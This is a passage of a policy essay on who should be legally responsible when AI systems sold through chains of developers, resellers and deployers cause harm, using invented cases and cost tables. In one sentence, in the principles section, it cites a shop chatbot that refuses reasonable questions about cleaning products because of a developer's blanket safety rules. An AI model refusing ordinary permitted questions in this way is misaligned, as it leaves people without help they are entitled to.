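### Four principles

Responsibility could fall on the company that chooses the audience, usually the integrator. The education company chose to sell to schools that send tablets home, and it is in a good position to test with that audience. Similarly, Article 25 of the EU's AI Act gives a provider's duties to a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

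But the company that chooses the audience is often small and can't change the model. The publisher might test with ten-year-olds, find that the model handles dieting badly and have no way to fix it. Several companies may also share control. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a developer releases a system. A developer keeps more control over a model offered through an API than over one whose weights others have downloaded.

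If responsibility follows knowledge of the model's weaknesses, the developer is the obvious choice. It has seen the test results and can correct a fault in every product at once. Making it pay for harm from weaknesses it kept quiet about would give it a reason to disclose them.

However, this principle could reward carelessness, because a developer that never tests with children doesn't know how its model fails them. The developer also can't see what happens beyond its accountability horizon. If it had to answer for every possible audience, it might restrict the model for everyone. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop whose chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products because the developer's safety rules forbid the subject.

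The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. In the Pennsylvania lighter cases, that was arguably the manufacturer. This approach aims to prevent the most harm for the money spent, and a court can apply it without deciding who is morally to blame.

Its main difficulty is that the cheapest precaution may be one that users could take. The nine-year-old's brother could keep her away from the homework helper with a passcode, but few people would want him to be held responsible for a company's product. Courts could avoid this by comparing only the companies in the chain, but they would still have to estimate the costs, and each company would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

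Finally, responsibility could fall on whoever profits from the wider reach. If the education company and the publisher both earn money from younger children, it seems fair for those earnings to pay for the children's injuries. The price of the workbook would then reflect its risks. But profit is a poor guide to who could have prevented an injury. A cloud marketplace may earn a commission on a product it can't change, and a developer that gives away its weights may earn nothing from a model that harms many people.

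Control and knowledge often belong to different companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that coherent accountability requires both at the same time.

### Two recent proposals

Hilbert proposes dividing responsibility according to the decisions people make at each stage. A model's answers may be unpredictable, but someone chose what to train it for, which safeguards to add and whom to offer it to. Hilbert sorts these decisions into five layers, applied here to the workbook.

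| Layer | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the model should optimise | The developer and its investors |
| 1 | Which data and feedback to use in training | The developer |
| 2 | Which audience, system prompt and safeguards to choose | The education company and the publisher |
| 3 | What to ask | The child |
| 4 | Whether to watch for harm and act on it | The companies running the product and, in Hilbert's scheme, its users |

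For each company in the chain, a court would ask whether the decision was the company's own, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share the company should pay. The share would be larger if the company had a more specific intention about the output, or if it knew or should have known more about the risk. A publisher that markets a workbook to ten-year-olds has made a more specific decision about them than a developer that released a general model. If the court can't separate the companies' contributions, it would hold them jointly liable.

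Hilbert acknowledges that it is hard to prove how much each company contributed to a harm. One suggested remedy comes from Superfund, the US system for cleaning up toxic waste, in which contributors must show that they are not liable. Courts could also presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care. Another option is a common fund, like the one that pays for vaccine injuries from a tax on each dose. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

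The layered approach works better for deliberate choices than for oversights. The nine-year-old sister can use the helper because nobody decided whether she should. A court could still hold the education company responsible for what it should have foreseen, but the court would learn little from the company's intentions.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, published in July 2026, proposes that organisations that regulators already supervise, such as banks, remain primarily responsible for what their AI systems do. It calls these organisations "users", although they are deployers in the sense used here. Developers and integrators would also be responsible for risks they add, according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

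A Dutch case supports keeping the deployer responsible. The tax authority used an automated system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this defence, insisting that an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output.

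Making deployers responsible can also influence their suppliers. The UK's financial regulator requires firms that outsource services to ensure that their suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data. Suppliers responded by offering contract terms designed for financial firms. A health regulator could try the same with clinics, but a clinic has less bargaining power than a bank. According to the paper, AI suppliers will probably also resist making promises about systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Microsoft, which sells AI to regulated organisations, funded the research and would benefit from a rule that holds its customers responsible first.

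### Who can put the harm right?

The company that should pay may not be able to fix the problem. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it, repairing it, compensating for it and preventing it from happening again. A response has to be possible, and the companies involved have to agree to it or be forced to accept it.

In their example, a hospital uses a transcription model and a sepsis model from different companies, both connected to its patient records. An update makes the transcription model worse at recognising some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The mistakes enter the records, and the sepsis model begins to underestimate some patients' risk. The sepsis model's developer loses customers and may never find out why.

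The hospital can stop the immediate harm by switching off the models, but only the transcription company can repair the fault, and it may not know that the sepsis model depends on its transcripts. The company that runs the record system deals with both suppliers, so it may be the first to notice the connection. But it didn't cause the fault, so a rule that assigns responsibility only to the company at fault would give it no reason to help.

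Who owns the products also matters. If one company supplied all three, it could trace the fault more easily, but it could also blame the hospital and delay the repair. If the suppliers were separate, the hospital could replace the sepsis model, but the new one might rely on the same faulty transcripts. The example is hypothetical and not based on interviews.

### A clinic that never saw the ban

The four principles can be tested on another invented case. A developer sells a general chatbot but bans medical use, because its tests show that the chatbot misses emergencies when people leave out symptoms. A reseller offers it to 200 clinics without telling them about the ban. One clinic puts the chatbot on its website for patients to use at night. A patient types that she has a bad headache, but doesn't mention that it came on within seconds. The chatbot tells her to rest. She has a brain haemorrhage,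 gets treatment too late and is left with a permanent disability.

| Principle | Developer | Reseller | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the audience | Could close the reseller's account | Chose to sell to clinics | Chose to give the tool to patients |
| Knowledge of weaknesses | Knew that the chatbot missed emergencies | Had the ban, but perhaps not the reason for it | Knew neither, but could have tested the tool |
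| Cheapest prevention | Could improve the model | Could pass on the ban | Could test with patients |
| Profit from wider reach | Earned usage fees | Earned a margin on each clinic | Saved staff time |

The reseller bears some responsibility under all four principles because it chose to sell to clinics, had received the ban and could easily have passed it on. The patient bears none under any of them because she had no reason to know which symptoms mattered.

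If responsibility depends mainly on control over the audience, the clinic comes first. If it depends mainly on knowledge of the danger, the developer does. The ban helps the developer under the first principle, because it tried to keep the chatbot away from patients. Under the second, the ban is evidence that the developer understood the danger, so a court could expect it to check whether resellers passed on the warning.

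Comparing the costs of prevention gives the clearest order. In this example, where all the figures are invented, the 200 clinics would together have ten serious injuries a year, spread evenly among them. If half the clinics would obey the ban, passing it on to the clinics prevents five injuries. An improved model prevents 60% of the remaining five, and testing prevents 80% of the two left after that.

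| Step, in order | Cost | Injuries prevented in a year | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reseller passes on the ban | €2,000 | 5 | €400 |
| The developer improves the model | €450,000 | 3 | €150,000 |
| The remaining 100 clinics test it with patients | €800,000 | 1.6 | €500,000 |

The reseller should act first, but that doesn't excuse the others. If a serious injury costs €1 million in care and lost income, all three steps are worth taking. Looking only for the company that can act most cheaply would overlook some of them.

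A sensible division would let the patient claim first from the clinic, which she knows and which gave her an untested tool. The clinic should then recover much of the compensation from the reseller, because it might not have bought the chatbot if it had seen the developer's ban on medical use. The developer's share should depend on whether it disclosed the reason for the ban and whether it ignored signs that clinics were using the chatbot.

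### The incentive not to look

Basing the developer's share of responsibility on what it noticed could discourage monitoring. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a company can plausibly claim ignorance if it monitors very little, whereas careful monitoring produces evidence against it. Monitoring for one regulator may also reveal breaches of rules that other regulators enforce.

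Suppose it would cost the developer €20,000 to check whether patients are using its chatbot, and there is a one in ten chance that they are. If they are, stopping them would cost €100,000, and failing to stop them would cause €1 million of harm. Checking, and stopping the use if necessary, would therefore cost €30,000 on average (€20,000 + 10% × €100,000). A developer liable only for what it knew would pay nothing if it didn't check. If it were liable for what it should have found out, not checking would cost it €100,000 on average (10% × €1 million), so it would have a reason to check.

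Blycha and colleagues argue that company directors already face a standard like this: they ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without approval, even if they don't. Strict liability would go further, but Blycha and colleagues warn that companies that can't manage or insure against it may be unable to use AI agents at all.

### Joint liability

Joint liability, which the EU's product liability rules already use, matters most when one company can't pay. Suppose a court awards the patient €1 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the reseller, 30% to the clinic and 20% to the developer. The reseller has only €50,000. If each company owes only its own share, the patient gets €550,000. With joint liability, she can get the full amount from the clinic or the developer, and those two companies have to cover the €450,000 the reseller can't pay.

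This gives the developer a reason to check its resellers' contracts and finances, since it may have to pay for their mistakes. It might also stop selling to small companies, including careful ones like the education company. Requiring resellers to carry insurance would reduce that risk. A common fund would also protect the patient, but it would weaken each company's reason to be careful unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

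### Mandatory audience declarations

A law could require each company in the chain to state which users its product is for and which users it has tested the product with. Under such a law, the reseller would have had to sign its own statement about medical use instead of leaving out the developer's. Widder and Nafus suggest something similar, a model card to which each company adds what it knows as the model changes hands.

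A declaration should count as evidence against a company that knowingly sells beyond what the declaration covers, and should not protect the company from claims. Companies should be allowed to answer "unknown" only for a limited time, because otherwise they would have another reason not to find out.

Declarations could also become a formality. Some of the engineers' companies gave ethics forms to contractors, and engineers who wanted to work on features for customers had little interest in writing model cards. A company has more reason to take a declaration seriously when customers read it before buying and can get a refund if it is false.

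### Shared incident reporting

If the clinic had to report the patient's injury to its suppliers, and the developer had to warn other customers, the other 199 clinics could switch off the chatbot within days. Joint liability might take years to affect them, and a declaration signed before the sale would not tell them that someone had been hurt.

But the clinic has a reason to stay silent, because a report could help the patient win her case. The UK's data protection regulator says it takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond to a breach. Lawmakers could give a stronger incentive to report by punishing the hiding of an incident more heavily than the incident itself. They could also prevent courts from treating a report as an admission of fault, while still letting the patient prove the same facts in other ways.

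Developers may not want to receive these reports either, since each one makes it harder to claim ignorance. So clinics should also send the reports to a regulator, which can record the date the developer was told.
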